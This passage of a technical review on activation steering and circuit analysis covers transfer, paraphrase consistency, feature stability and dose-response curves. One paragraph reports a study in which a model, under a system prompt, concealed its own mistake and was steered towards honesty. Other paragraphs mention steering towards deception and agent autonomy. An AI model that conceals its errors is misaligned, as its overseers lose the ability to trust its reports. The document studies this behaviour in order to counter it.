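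Tan and colleagues also tested their vectors under new instructions. They added text that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, either as a system prompt or just before the question. A weaker effect could mean that the vector does not transfer, or that the behaviour is now harder to steer with any vector. To distinguish these explanations, they calculated relative steerability, which is the old vector's steerability in the new setting divided by that of a vector computed in that setting. If the old vector's steerability is 0.6 and the new one's is 0.8, the relative steerability is 0.75.

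Behaviours that steered well under the original instructions mostly did so under the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.891 in Llama and 0.694 in Qwen. Rank correlation measures only the order of the behaviours, so it would be just as high if every vector had lost half its strength. On average, the vectors worked less well under the new instructions, especially in Qwen.

Vectors transferred somewhat better between settings in which the unsteered model already behaved similarly. The correlation between the difference in propensity and relative steerability was −0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen. The relationship is weak, but it is inconvenient, because people usually steer a model to get behaviour that it would not otherwise show. (A later section covers the larger change from chat to an agent program.)

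### Consistency across paraphrases

A smaller change is to say the same thing in other words. Barez and colleagues define a score for how consistent an intervention's effect is across paraphrases. Let $s(x')$ be the effect on a paraphrase $x'$, measured as the intact model's score minus its score after the intervention. Then

$$\text{Consistency} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{x'}[s(x')]}{\mathbb{E}_{x'}[s(x')^2]}\right]$$

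The variance and the average inside the brackets run over the paraphrases of one prompt $x$, and the outer average runs over prompts. Since a variance equals the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, the expression in brackets is the square of the mean effect divided by the mean of the squared effects. It lies between 0 and 1, but is undefined if every effect is zero. The table gives examples for a single prompt.

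| Effects on five paraphrases | Mean effect | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.86 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5, −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |

A score of 1 means the effect is the same on every paraphrase, and 0 means the effects cancel out. As the last two rows show, an effect that is always reversed or always negligible also scores 1. In the earlier example, where 30 of 100 prompts moved the wrong way, consistency would be 1 if each prompt's paraphrases all behaved like the original. Researchers should therefore also report the mean effect and the fraction of reversals.

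Low scores also need a baseline. If an intervention moves each paraphrase by the same amount in a random direction, the expected score with $K$ paraphrases is $1/K$. With five paraphrases, a score of 0.2 is therefore no better than chance.

The paraphrases must keep the task the same. *Beyond Patching* (2026), a paper on finding circuits, uses five paraphrases for each prompt or template. In a task about coloured objects, "What is brown?" becomes "Which item is brown?", or the clauses that list the objects change order. The final token of the main sentence stays the same, which helps with methods that read or change activations at a particular token. In a task about people's citizenship, the paraphrases can't use any word from a list of more than 50 words for countries, nationalities and languages, because one of those could give the answer away.

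### Circuits outside their original prompts

Researchers usually find a circuit with prompts from a few templates, so the circuit may depend on those templates. They can check this by searching again with new prompts and comparing the two lists of components. They can also test whether the original circuit still works on the new prompts, which does not always give the same result as the first check.

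*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies models that rate text, for example by scoring how grammatical a sentence is or how far one statement follows from another. It compares circuits by their overlap, which is the number of connections that appear in both circuits divided by the number that appear in either. On the second of these tasks, Qwen2.5-7B's circuits for the original and reworded instructions overlapped by 74.9%. Circuits from two halves of the same data, with the same wording, overlapped by only 65–70%, and random circuits by less than 5%. Rewording therefore changed the circuit no more than choosing different examples did.

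*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports a very different result for GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement. The circuits fell into two groups depending on the template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. The paper concludes that the model uses different circuits for different templates. If so, changing one circuit may leave the behaviour intact on prompts that use the other.

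Two circuits may also overlap little because of how the search selects connections, even if the model computes its answer in much the same way. *Query Circuits* (2025) looks for the circuit behind a model's answer to a single prompt. Sometimes the circuit found on a prompt failed to reproduce the model's performance on that prompt, while a circuit found on a paraphrase succeeded. The search scores every connection and uses the scores to choose which to keep, so small differences in scores can change the selection considerably. To show that the model uses different circuits for two templates, a researcher should also ablate each circuit on the other template's prompts.

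*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) keeps one agreement circuit fixed and tests it on new prompts. On the main template, the circuit had a sufficiency of 83%. The researchers then changed the template in six ways to see whether the circuit relied on the exact positions of the subject and the verb. Sufficiency stayed between 81% and 88% except when they inserted an adverb just before the verb. They also patched the circuit's activations from one template into another. Activations from the other templates worked in a template called "simple", but not the reverse, so testing only one direction would have led to the wrong conclusion about transfer.

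A circuit's activity on a new format may also predict whether the model will succeed there. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) located a circuit using problems written in digits, which models solve well, then measured how much models used it on three verbal formats. This measure predicted which formats were hardest, which models generalised best and which individual problems they solved. Models almost always failed when they did not use the circuit and sometimes failed when they did, so the test predicts failure better than success. It requires knowing which format is easier, but not the correct answers. The evidence is correlational, because the study measured the circuit's activity on the verbal problems without changing it.

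A circuit can depend on small details of the prompt template, as the task with Mary and John shows. The prompt can begin with "Mary and John" or "John and Mary", and the answer is "Mary" either way. Earlier work treated the two orders as the same. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) traced sparse autoencoder features through GPT-2 small and found subtle differences between the circuits for the two orders, although both agreed closely with the known attention heads. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) uses a dataset with equal numbers of both orders, so that neither dominates the average.

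Other variants test the usual explanation of the circuit, which is that it detects the repeated name and suppresses it, leaving the other name as the answer. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) adds sentences in which Mary is happy and then sits on a bench. Her name now appears three times and John's twice, so a circuit that suppresses the most repeated name should wrongly answer "John". With only one extra sentence, both names appear twice and no clear prediction follows. If a circuit still favoured "Mary" on such prompts, the researchers might have found the right heads but misunderstood what those heads compute.

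A circuit's score on new prompts also depends on what replaces the activations in the rest of the network. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* argues that this choice of ablation partly determines the task the circuit has to perform. For example, activations averaged over prompts from one template still carry the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to choose the right name. The score might fall on a new template only because the averages came from the old one. Recomputing the averages on the new template would test this.

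### The same component in another model

To repeat an experiment in a second model, a researcher must decide which component corresponds to the one studied in the first. The order of attention heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no particular reason to expect the first head in layer 3 to do the same thing in both models, even if they have the same design and training data.

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five axes along which components of different models can correspond. The minimum requirement is functional correspondence, which means that the components do the same job. Components correspond developmentally if they appear at a similar point in training, positionally if they sit at a similar depth, relationally if they interact with other components in the same way, and configurationally if they occupy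 a similar region in the space of weights or activations. Induction heads, for example, meet the first four criteria. They appear in models of many sizes, follow similar paths during training, tend to sit at similar relative depths, and work together with heads that attend to the previous token.

Trott tested two of the axes on heads that attend to the previous token. He used Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, each trained nine times from different random seeds, which set the starting weights. He examined 16 checkpoints (saved versions from different points in training), most of them from the first 1,000 steps. Each model read ten English stories of about 1,000 words. For a head $h$ and a sentence of $n$ tokens, he calculated

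$$R_h = \frac{A_h(2,1) + A_h(3,2) + \dots + A_h(n,n-1)}{n-1}$$

where $A_h(i,j)$ is the share of its attention that the head directs from token $i$ to token $j$. A score of 1 would mean that the head always looks only at the previous token.

The heads appeared at very similar times, after about 1,000 training steps (2 billion tokens). A single curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variation in their highest scores over training. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier, and the heads' scores rose faster and peaked higher. The heads' positions were much less consistent than their timing. In the smallest model, they tended to appear in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Across model sizes, there was only some sign of a peak in the middle layers. A claim that such heads form early in training would therefore carry over to another Pythia run, but a claim about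 a particular layer might not.

The average correlation between two models' curves was 0.99 for runs of the same size and 0.95 for runs of different sizes. Any two curves that stay low and then rise at about the same time will be strongly correlated, so these numbers are weaker evidence than the similar timing of the rise. The study measured only where the heads attend, so it does not show that they have the same effect on the models' predictions. Trott deliberately chose a simple kind of head and closely related models, reasoning that if findings can generalise at all, they should do so here.

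Trott argues that automated tools for finding the relevant circuit in each new model would not remove the need to generalise between models, because researchers would still need a way to describe how the resulting circuits are alike or different. Generalisation across random seeds is also hard to test in practice because most developers release only one training run of each model. Pythia and OLMo 2 are among the few exceptions, so most evidence about random seeds comes from fairly small models.

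Tan and colleagues' comparison of Llama and Qwen tests the functional axis for steering. Behaviours that steered well in one model tended to steer well in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.769, or 0.586 under changed instructions. Each model had its own vector, computed at its own layer, so the result suggests that steerability depends largely on the behaviour and the questions used to measure it. It is not evidence that a vector from one model would work in another.

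### Features from different training runs

Training a sparse autoencoder also starts from random weights, so two researchers who train autoencoders on the same model and data may get different features, and each may intervene on a feature the other does not have. Barez and colleagues measure how consistent the features are by training the autoencoder several times and averaging the similarity between every pair of runs. To compare two runs, a researcher can match each feature in one with a feature in the other to maximise the total cosine similarity.

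Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the features were shared between random seeds. They found the same problem at several layers of three models and with several autoencoder designs, though the standard design was more stable than TopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features. They conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up a model's activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

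Features that fail to reappear in another training run may still be meaningful. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated each feature's chance of reappearing. The stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. However, groups of unstable features often reflected the same low-dimensional subspace in every run, but each autoencoder divided that subspace into different features.

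Suppose a model uses a plane within its activation space. One autoencoder describes that plane with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another uses (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). No feature in one has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with any feature in the other, so a strict matching test would count them all as different. Yet both pairs span the same plane, so any vector a researcher can add to the activations using one pair can also be made from the other.

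An intervention on a single feature is harder to reproduce than one on a whole subspace. The formality direction is an average of ten features from one autoencoder, and another training run might not produce the same ten. The new features' average could still point in a similar direction if both runs recovered the same subspace. Kialy and colleagues could test this by repeating the selection with a second autoencoder and calculating the cosine between the two averages.

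## How the effect changes with the strength of the intervention

An effect that holds on new prompts and in new models may still depend on the strength of the intervention. Yap's autonomy vector raised the number of self-initiated tool calls by about one standard deviation at multiplier 2, but stopped the model from making any at multiplier 5. A researcher who had tested only multiplier 5 would have concluded that the vector suppresses tool use.

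A sweep repeats the experiment at a series of intervention strengths, or doses. The resulting dose–response curve shows where the effect begins, where it peaks and where the output breaks down. It can also strengthen the case that the component causes the behaviour.

### What a graded response is evidence for

If a direction drives a behaviour, pushing the model's activations further along it should usually change the behaviour more, and pushing them the other way should have the opposite effect. If the push is disrupting the model more generally, it is more likely to cause the same kind of change either way.

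Berg and Kaiser used this reasoning to test whether a direction for valence (how good or bad a state is) affects a model's choices. They gave the model descriptions of two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7", and steered it only while it processed the descriptions of one of them. They then switched the steering off and measured how strongly the model preferred that zone. The text was the same at every steering strength, so only the internal states stored from earlier tokens could change the preference. In OLMo-2-32B, the preference rose steadily as steering went from negative through zero to positive, while random directions of the same size had much smaller effects.

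The random directions serve as a control because disruption can also grow with the dose. In Gemma-3-27B, steering of any kind tended to lower the preference for the steered zone, with a larger drop at higher doses. Berg and Kaiser also tried directions for unrelated contrasts, such as indoor and outdoor, and some of these shifted the choice the same way whether the sign was positive or negative. A sweep is therefore most informative when it covers both signs and includes a matched random control at each dose.

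An intervention can be poor even if the response rises with every dose. Zhang measured 48 dose–response curves for refusal in Qwen3-1.7B, each with ten doses, and the response rose at every step in all of them. Zhang then applied the opposite intervention to prompts that already showed the target behaviour. An intervention passed if the result ended up at least twice as close to the original behaviour as to the target, and none did. Zhang scored the order of the curves by rank correlation, which ignores the size of each increase, so a curve that rises by a trivial amount at each dose scores as well as one that reaches the target.

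A curve can also rise in one run and fall in another. In Zhang's experiments on science questions with a fixed direction, each method of choosing components produced four strongly rising curves and four strongly falling ones. Any one of those runs alone would have looked like good evidence.

### The four-parameter logistic curve

Pharmacologists often summarise a dose–response curve by fitting a logistic function with four parameters:

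$$E(d) = E_0 + \frac{E_{\max} - E_0}{1 + (\mathrm{EC}_{50}/d)^{n}}$$

Here $E(d)$ is the response at dose $d$, $E_0$ is the response without intervention, and $E_{\max}$ is the level the response approaches at high doses. The EC50 is the dose at which the response is halfway between $E_0$ and $E_{\max}$, and $n$ sets how steep the curve is. Efficacy is the distance from $E_0$ to $E_{\max}$, and a lower EC50 means greater potency.

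The two imaginary directions in the first section both lower a formality score. Direction A has an EC50 of 10 and can lower the score by at most 0.1, while direction B has an EC50 of 60 and can lower it by at most 0.3. Suppose $n = 2$ for both. At strength 30, B lowers the score by 0.3 / (1 + (60/30)²) = 0.3 / 5 = 0.06. Other strengths give the following results.

| Strength | Fall in score with A | Fall in score with B |
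|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.050 | 0.008 |
| 20 | 0.080 | 0.030 |
| 30 | 0.090 | 0.060 |
| 60 | 0.097 | 0.150 |
| 100 | 0.099 | 0.221 |
| 180 | 0.100 | 0.270 |

A has the larger effect up to a strength of about 41, and B does above that. The steepness, $n$, determines the range of strengths over which the effect rises. With $n = 2$, B goes from 10% to 90% of its full effect between strengths 20 and 180, a ninefold increase. With $n = 4$, the same rise would take only a threefold increase, from about 35 to 104, and the effect would seem to switch on suddenly.

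This curve can be hard to fit to a language model, because the text may break down before the response levels off. If B's usable range ended at strength 100, as it did for Kialy and colleagues' formality direction, a researcher would see only 74% of B's full effect and have to infer the rest. A curve with a maximum of 0.35, an EC50 of 70 and a steepness of 1.8 stays within 0.01 of B's curve at every strength up to 100, so noisy data would not be enough to tell the two apart. It is then safer to report the largest effect within the usable range and to say that any EC50 depends on the fit.

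The function also has no way to turn back down, so it fits only the doses below the peak. And since it assumes positive doses, researchers who steer in both directions need a version in which $e^{-k(\alpha - \alpha_{50})}$ replaces $(\mathrm{EC}_{50}/d)^n$, where $\alpha_{50}$ is the midpoint and $k$ the steepness. (The next section compares curves fitted in two different settings.)

### Units for the dose

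Intervention strengths are not comparable across models even when every direction is scaled to length one, because the models' activations differ in size. Adding a vector of length 30 is a large change to a residual stream activation of length 100 but a small change to one of length 1,000.

Berg and Kaiser therefore set the push at dose $d$ to

$$d \,\rho\, R\, \frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

where $R$ is the typical length of the residual stream on neutral text and $\rho$ is the largest fraction of that length that passed their tests. The fraction was 0.15 for Gemma-3-27B, 0.30 for OLMo-2-32B and three Qwen models, 0.60 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.70 for Mistral-Small-24B. At dose 1, the push on Mistral was thus nearly five times as large, relative to its activations, as the push on Gemma. Dividing by activation size puts the pushes on a common scale, but models tolerate very different amounts on that scale.

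"Activation size" can mean two things. Yap reports that the tool-use vector at multiplier 3 was 12.8 times the "RMS norm" of the residual stream, and that the model still wrote coherent output in 74% of scenarios. If the norm is the length of the whole stream, the vector was 12.8 times as long as the stream. But in transformers, the term usually refers to the typical size of a single number in the stream. This stream has 2,048 numbers, so its length is about 45 times that size, and the vector would be only 28% as long as the stream. The second reading fits much better with Berg and Kaiser's fractions.

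The strength of intervention a model tolerates also varies between its layers. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) used one set of coefficients at several layers of Gemma-2-2B, scaling them by the size of each layer's activations. That size was about 188 at layer 24 and 75 at layer 22, so the same coefficients produced an intervention about 2.5 times as strong at layer 24, where the output collapsed. Scaling by activation size therefore did not make the two layers equally tolerant. Khan and colleagues recommend choosing the strengths separately for each layer.

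The unit of dose can also be based on the behaviour being changed. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, steered Llama-3.3-70B towards honesty when its system prompt told it to conceal a mistake. A dose of 1 was the average distance between honest and dishonest responses along the steering direction. This unit makes the dose easier to interpret but does not determine the best dose, which was 4 for honesty and 2 in a similar experiment on compassion. A second method in the same paper moves only the tokens on the dishonest side of a boundary and places them a chosen number of standard deviations beyond the average honest response. Its best coefficient was 36 for the same behaviour at the same layer.

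### A theory of steering strength

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives how the effect of steering changes with its strength in a simplified language model, then compares the results with those from eleven real models.

In the simplified model, each concept is a separate group of tokens, and every context contains tokens from only one concept. A token has the same probability after every context of its own concept, and a lower fixed probability after all other contexts. The model stores one vector $h_c$ for each context $c$ and multiplies it by a matrix to get the logits, with no attention or layers in between. Training has made its probabilities match the data exactly. The steering vector is the average of $h_c$ over contexts that show the concept, minus the average over contexts that do not.

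The effect of steering then depends on one number per token, its log-odds $M(z)$. This is the average log-probability of token $z$ after contexts that show the concept, minus its average log-probability after the comparison contexts. Steering at strength $\alpha$ multiplies each token's probability by $e^{\alpha M(z)}$ and rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

$$p_\alpha(z \mid c) = \frac{p(z \mid c)\, e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z' \mid c)\, e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

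For example, suppose the concept is joy and there are only three tokens: "ecstatic" with log-odds of 3, "happy" with 2 and "table" with 0.

| $\alpha$ | "ecstatic" | "happy" | "table" | Both joy words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.14 | under 0.01 | over 0.99 |

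The probability of "happy" rises and then falls as steering gets stronger, even though it is a joy word. A token gains probability as long as its log-odds are above the average for all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. Stronger steering raises that average. At a strength of about 1.7, it passes 2, the log-odds of "happy", after which "happy" loses probability to "ecstatic". Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the probability of nearly every token rises to a single peak and then falls. The exceptions are the tokens with the highest log-odds, which keep rising, and those with the lowest, which keep falling. Tokens outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than tokens inside it. The peak also depends on the context, so the best strength may differ from prompt to prompt.

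The combined probability of the two joy words follows an S-shaped curve, as the last column shows. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the target concept's probability always rises along this kind of curve as the strength increases. The probability of a concept with neither the highest nor the lowest log-odds approaches zero at both extremes of strength.

They also work out the cost in cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which is higher when the model gives less probability to the token that actually comes next. For small strengths the increase is

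$$\Delta \mathrm{CE} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha^2\, \mathrm{Var}(M)$$

where the variance runs over the tokens the unsteered model would predict, averaged over contexts. In the example the variance is 0.41. At a strength of 0.1, the formula gives an increase of 0.0020 and the exact value is 0.0022, but at a strength of 1 it gives 0.20 and the exact value is 0.36. Near zero, then, doubling the dose roughly doubles the change in the concept's probability and quadruples the loss.

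Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily worsens overall performance. In their model, any change to the predictions would do so, because the predictions already match the data exactly. The result applies to text like the training data, so steering could still improve a model's performance on a particular task.

As the strength of steering increases, a real transformer's output provably approaches a fixed set of probabilities that depends on the steering vector and not on the prompt. This happens because the transformer rescales its activations to a standard size before each attention and MLP step and before the output. If the added vector is a hundred times as long as the original activation, the original makes up only about 1% of the rescaled activation. The loss should therefore level off at very large strengths instead of rising forever.

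Several assumptions behind the other theorems are unrealistic, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues partly acknowledge. Real contexts mix concepts, and an abstract concept such as dishonesty has no fixed list of words. They defend the assumption of perfect training by arguing that language models memorise much of their training data, but this defence hardly applies to text the model has never seen. The simplified model also leaves out how later layers respond to the intervention.

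Tests on real models, which covered twelve concepts such as joy and evil, mostly agreed with the theory. The probabilities of many tokens rose and fell as predicted, but the plots showed only tokens that were among the most likely at a strength of 200, so they are weak evidence about the rest of the vocabulary. The most likely tokens at high strengths were generally not those with the most extreme log-odds, except when the researchers steered at the final layer. On a million tokens of web text, the loss rose as the strength moved away from zero in either direction, then levelled off at large strengths.

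To measure the effect on whole concepts, they sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at each strength and had another model judge whether the concept was present. Most of the curves were S-shaped. In the exceptions, punctuation sometimes became the most likely next token and the output degenerated.

### The shapes that researchers have measured

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from pirate talk to deception, with coefficients from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 scored how strongly each response showed the behaviour and how coherent and relevant it was. As the coefficient increased, the behaviour score usually rose, peaked at low to moderate values and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell steadily. A minority of behaviours, mainly those involving formatting and style, benefited from stronger steering.

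An inverted U is compatible with the S-shaped curve in the theory, because that curve describes the probability of a concept's tokens, while a judge has to recognise the behaviour in a whole response. If 90% of coherent responses show the behaviour but only half of all responses are still coherent, the judge will find it in about 45% of all responses. The score can therefore fall while the push towards the concept is still growing.

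The study is better evidence for this common shape than for which behaviours respond best. Persona archetypes such as pirates had higher peaks than personality traits in the sweep, but the order reversed in a separate comparison with prompting, where steering averaged 90.8 out of 100 for personality traits and 67.1 for persona archetypes.

The quality of the vector also affects the coefficient at which the effect peaks. For a vegan persona, vectors computed from few examples worked best at low coefficients, while those computed from more examples kept improving as the coefficient rose and broke down at higher values. The size of the difference between positive and negative examples did not predict steering success across the 50 behaviours (correlation −0.045). Braun found that a larger difference did predict steerability, but measured it relative to the spread within each group and tested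 multiple-choice answers instead of written responses.

Yap found three different relationships between steering strength and effect in a single model, Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B. The table gives the change in self-initiated tool calls, in standard deviations, when Yap steered every token. In brackets is the percentage of scenarios without any tool call, which was 38% without steering.

| Multiplier | Autonomy | Tool use | Deference |
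|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.47 (22%) | +0.32 (52%) | +0.12 (58%) |
| 2 | +1.01 (30%) | +0.63 (58%) | +0.76 (46%) |
| 3 | +1.04 (36%) | +0.39 (26%) | −0.50 (100%) |
| 5 | −0.50 (100%) | – | – |

Autonomy and deference rise and then collapse as the multiplier increases, which Yap calls an inverted U. Yap describes the tool-use vector as having a threshold. At multiplier 2, more scenarios than usual had no tool call. At 3, the model entered a different mode and made 4.26 calls per scenario, 88% of them web searches. The vectors for persistence and risk-taking mostly produced a third pattern, in which the model asked the user for help less often but did nothing in place of asking.

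The threshold is the least certain of these shapes because it is based on three doses and the measures give conflicting results. Between multipliers 2 and 3, the average number of self-initiated calls rose from 1.48 to 4.00, but the effect in standard deviations fell. The standard deviation must have grown about fivefold, from roughly 1.9 to 9.5, so the number of calls probably rose very sharply in some scenarios and little in others. Testing more closely spaced doses and reporting results for each scenario would show whether there is a real jump.

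Yap made each vector from a linear probe, a simple model trained to predict the trait from sparse autoencoder features. A probe's accuracy did not predict the shape of its vector's dose–response curve. The probes for risk-taking and tool use used the same features at the same layer and explained almost the same share of the variance (0.795 and 0.792), and their vectors had similar lengths. Yet one vector changed what the model did, while the other only suppressed its usual behaviour. The deference vector also worked, although its probe was less accurate (0.737). Five traits are too few to rule out a weak relationship, but the matched pair shows that an accurate probe does not guarantee a useful curve.

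The effect can also depend on how a researcher spreads the steering over a conversation, not only on the total amount. Berg and Kaiser compared steering at full strength during one description of a zone with steering at one-sixth strength during six descriptions. The total was the same, but the single strong exposure generally had a larger effect on the model's choice.

### How researchers set the usable range

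Researchers need one test for the lower end of the usable range of intervention strengths, where the target behaviour starts to change, and another for the upper end, where the output breaks down.

Simple rules can detect the worst kinds of breakdown. Berg and Kaiser flagged a response if it had fewer than four words, if more than half of its three-word sequences were repeats, or if it had fewer than five different words in every twenty. A dose passed if at least 75% of responses had none of these faults. These rules take little compute and are easy to reproduce, but they don't catch fluent nonsense.

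For the lower end, Berg and Kaiser had the model re-read its own steered text with the steering switched off, and measured where the activations fell along the valence direction. They switched it off because steering itself shifts the activations along that direction, even if it has no effect on the text. Any shift that remains must come from the words. They required a shift in the intended direction with a $t$ statistic of at least 2, and took the strongest dose at which both positive and negative steering passed both tests. If a direction produced coherent text but never passed the second test, they used the strongest coherent dose. For a given shift, $t$ grows with the number of responses, so with a large enough sample a very small shift would pass.

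Re-reading can also test the upper end. Herbster and colleagues gave the steered response to the unsteered model and calculated its cross-entropy:

$$H = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \text{prompt})$$

Here $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the response, $T$ is the number of tokens, and $P$ is the unsteered model's probability for that token. The prompt asked for honest or compassionate behaviour, so a high value means the text is unlike what the model would write if it behaved well. But a loop of repeated words can have a low value because it is easy to predict. Khan and colleagues therefore combined this kind of check with others, discarding responses that had fewer than five tokens, contained the same token more than 15 times in a row, or had a cross-entropy above 5.

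Discarding bad responses can distort the curve. At layer 20, the filter removed about 24% of the responses, and only the rest counted towards the behaviour score. Suppose 60 of 100 responses at some dose are degenerate and 30 of the other 40 are refusals. The refusal rate is 75% if the degenerate responses are excluded and 30% if they are included. Reporting the share of discarded responses at each dose would let readers work out both rates.

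Herbster and colleagues used a language model as judge to find the dose with the highest honesty or compassion score that kept coherence at 90% or more of its level in a well-behaved, unsteered model. That level was 95 out of 100 in the honesty experiment, so the minimum was 85.5. At dose 4, fixed steering raised the honesty score from 24 to 75, compared with 93 for the well-behaved model, and coherence was 89. They report scores from the same sweep they used to pick the dose, which probably inflates those scores somewhat.

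A range set on single responses may also be too wide for long conversations. In the compassion experiment, dose 2 met the coherence limit on single responses, but coherence declined over a ten-turn conversation. The share of repeated four-word sequences within a response rose from about 4% to 18%. Coherence scores also miss other kinds of damage, which the later section on side effects covers.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues propose a similar two-step procedure. The researcher first finds the strongest dose that does not cause clear degeneration, such as output that no longer depends on the prompt, and then searches below it for the dose that best expresses the concept while keeping loss within a set limit. The theory narrows the search but does not determine the limit, which depends on how much loss of quality the user can accept.

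### Whether feature geometry predicts the dose needed

Sweeps are expensive when there are thousands of features to choose from. Khan and colleagues asked whether the directions in a sparse autoencoder could show in advance which features need a small dose. They defined the required dose for a feature $f$ as

$$\alpha^*(f) = \min\{\alpha : B(\alpha, f) - B(0) \geq 0.10\}$$

where $B$ is the share of prompts that the model refuses. In other words, it is the smallest tested dose that raises the refusal rate by ten percentage points.

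This quantity depends on both potency and efficacy. For the two formality directions above, if the threshold were a fall of 0.05, the dose would be 10 for A and about 27 for B. If it were a fall of 0.15, the dose would be 60 for B, and A would never reach the threshold. The ranking of features can therefore depend on the threshold, although Khan and colleagues found similar correlations for thresholds from 0.05 to 0.20.

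They expected features with many close neighbours to need smaller doses, because steering a feature also moves activations along overlapping directions, which may promote refusal too. They measured crowding as each feature's average cosine similarity with its 50 nearest neighbours. In Gemma-2-9B at layer 20, more crowded features tended to need smaller doses (rank correlation −0.546 across 73 features). In that model, the neighbours of easily steered features were also about 3.4 times as closely aligned with the average refusal direction as the neighbours of other features, which supports this explanation.

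The relationship was weaker elsewhere. In Gemma-2-2B, the correlation was −0.288 at layer 20 and −0.512 at layer 22. There was no clear relationship at layer 24, where the output had collapsed. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation was about −0.2 at two layers. In Qwen3-8B, the features that never reached the threshold tended to be crowded, which is the opposite of what the explanation predicts. Among the features that did reach it, the correlation was about zero.

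Crowding barely predicts the size of the required dose. A regression on the geometric measures explained at most 7% of the variance in the log required dose. This is partly because the set of tested doses was coarse. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, 87 of the 88 features that reached the threshold did so at a dose of 2, 3 or 5, which leaves little variation to predict. The keyword test also found only 57.5% of the refusals that an independent judge identified, so many of the required doses are probably overestimated.

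With a larger autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, the geometric measure of crowding correlated more strongly with the required dose (−0.435) than the change in refusals in a single test at a dose of 1 did (−0.339). Researchers could use crowding to decide which features to test first in models where the relationship holds, but they would still need to test a range of doses to find the required one.

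## Potency and efficacy when the same intervention moves to a new setting

An intervention can weaken in a new setting by losing potency, so that it needs a larger dose for the same effect, or by losing efficacy, so that no dose reaches the old maximum effect. Raising the dose makes up for lost potency if the output does not break down first, but it cannot make up for lost efficacy.

Researchers often summarise the change as a gain ratio, the effect in the new setting divided by the effect in the old one at the same dose. Suppose a steering direction has an EC50 of 10 and a maximum effect of 1 in ordinary chat, but an EC50 of 6 and a maximum effect of 0.85 inside an agent program, where the model works through a task in steps and can call tools. Both dose-response curves are logistic with a steepness of 2. The direction is therefore more potent in the agent but has less efficacy.

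| Dose | Effect in chat | Effect in the agent | Gain ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 2.21 |
| 4 | 0.138 | 0.262 | 1.90 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.625 | 1.25 |
| 20 | 0.800 | 0.780 | 0.97 |
| 40 | 0.941 | 0.831 | 0.88 |

A researcher who tests only dose 4 will conclude that the agent nearly doubles the effect, and one who tests only dose 20 will conclude that it makes almost no difference. The algebra shows why. With subscripts $a$ for the agent and $c$ for chat, and the same steepness $n$ in both, the ratio at dose $d$ is

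$$\frac{E_a(d)}{E_c(d)} = \frac{E_{\max,a}}{E_{\max,c}} \cdot \frac{1+(\mathrm{EC}_{50,c}/d)^n}{1+(\mathrm{EC}_{50,a}/d)^n}$$

At very high doses the second fraction approaches 1, so the gain ratio approaches the ratio of the maxima, 0.85. At very low doses the gain ratio approaches 0.85 × (10/6)² = 2.36, which depends on both potency and efficacy. The gain ratio therefore isolates efficacy only at very high doses, where a language model's output has often already broken down.

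Opposite changes in potency can also give the same ratio. A second agent with a maximum of 1 and an EC50 of 10.7 would have an effect of 0.78 at dose 20, so its gain ratio would also be 0.97, although its potency has fallen slightly. Summing the effects at several doses does not solve the problem, because the ratio still depends on which doses are included. In the table, it is 1.44 for doses 2, 4 and 10, but 0.93 for doses 20 and 40.

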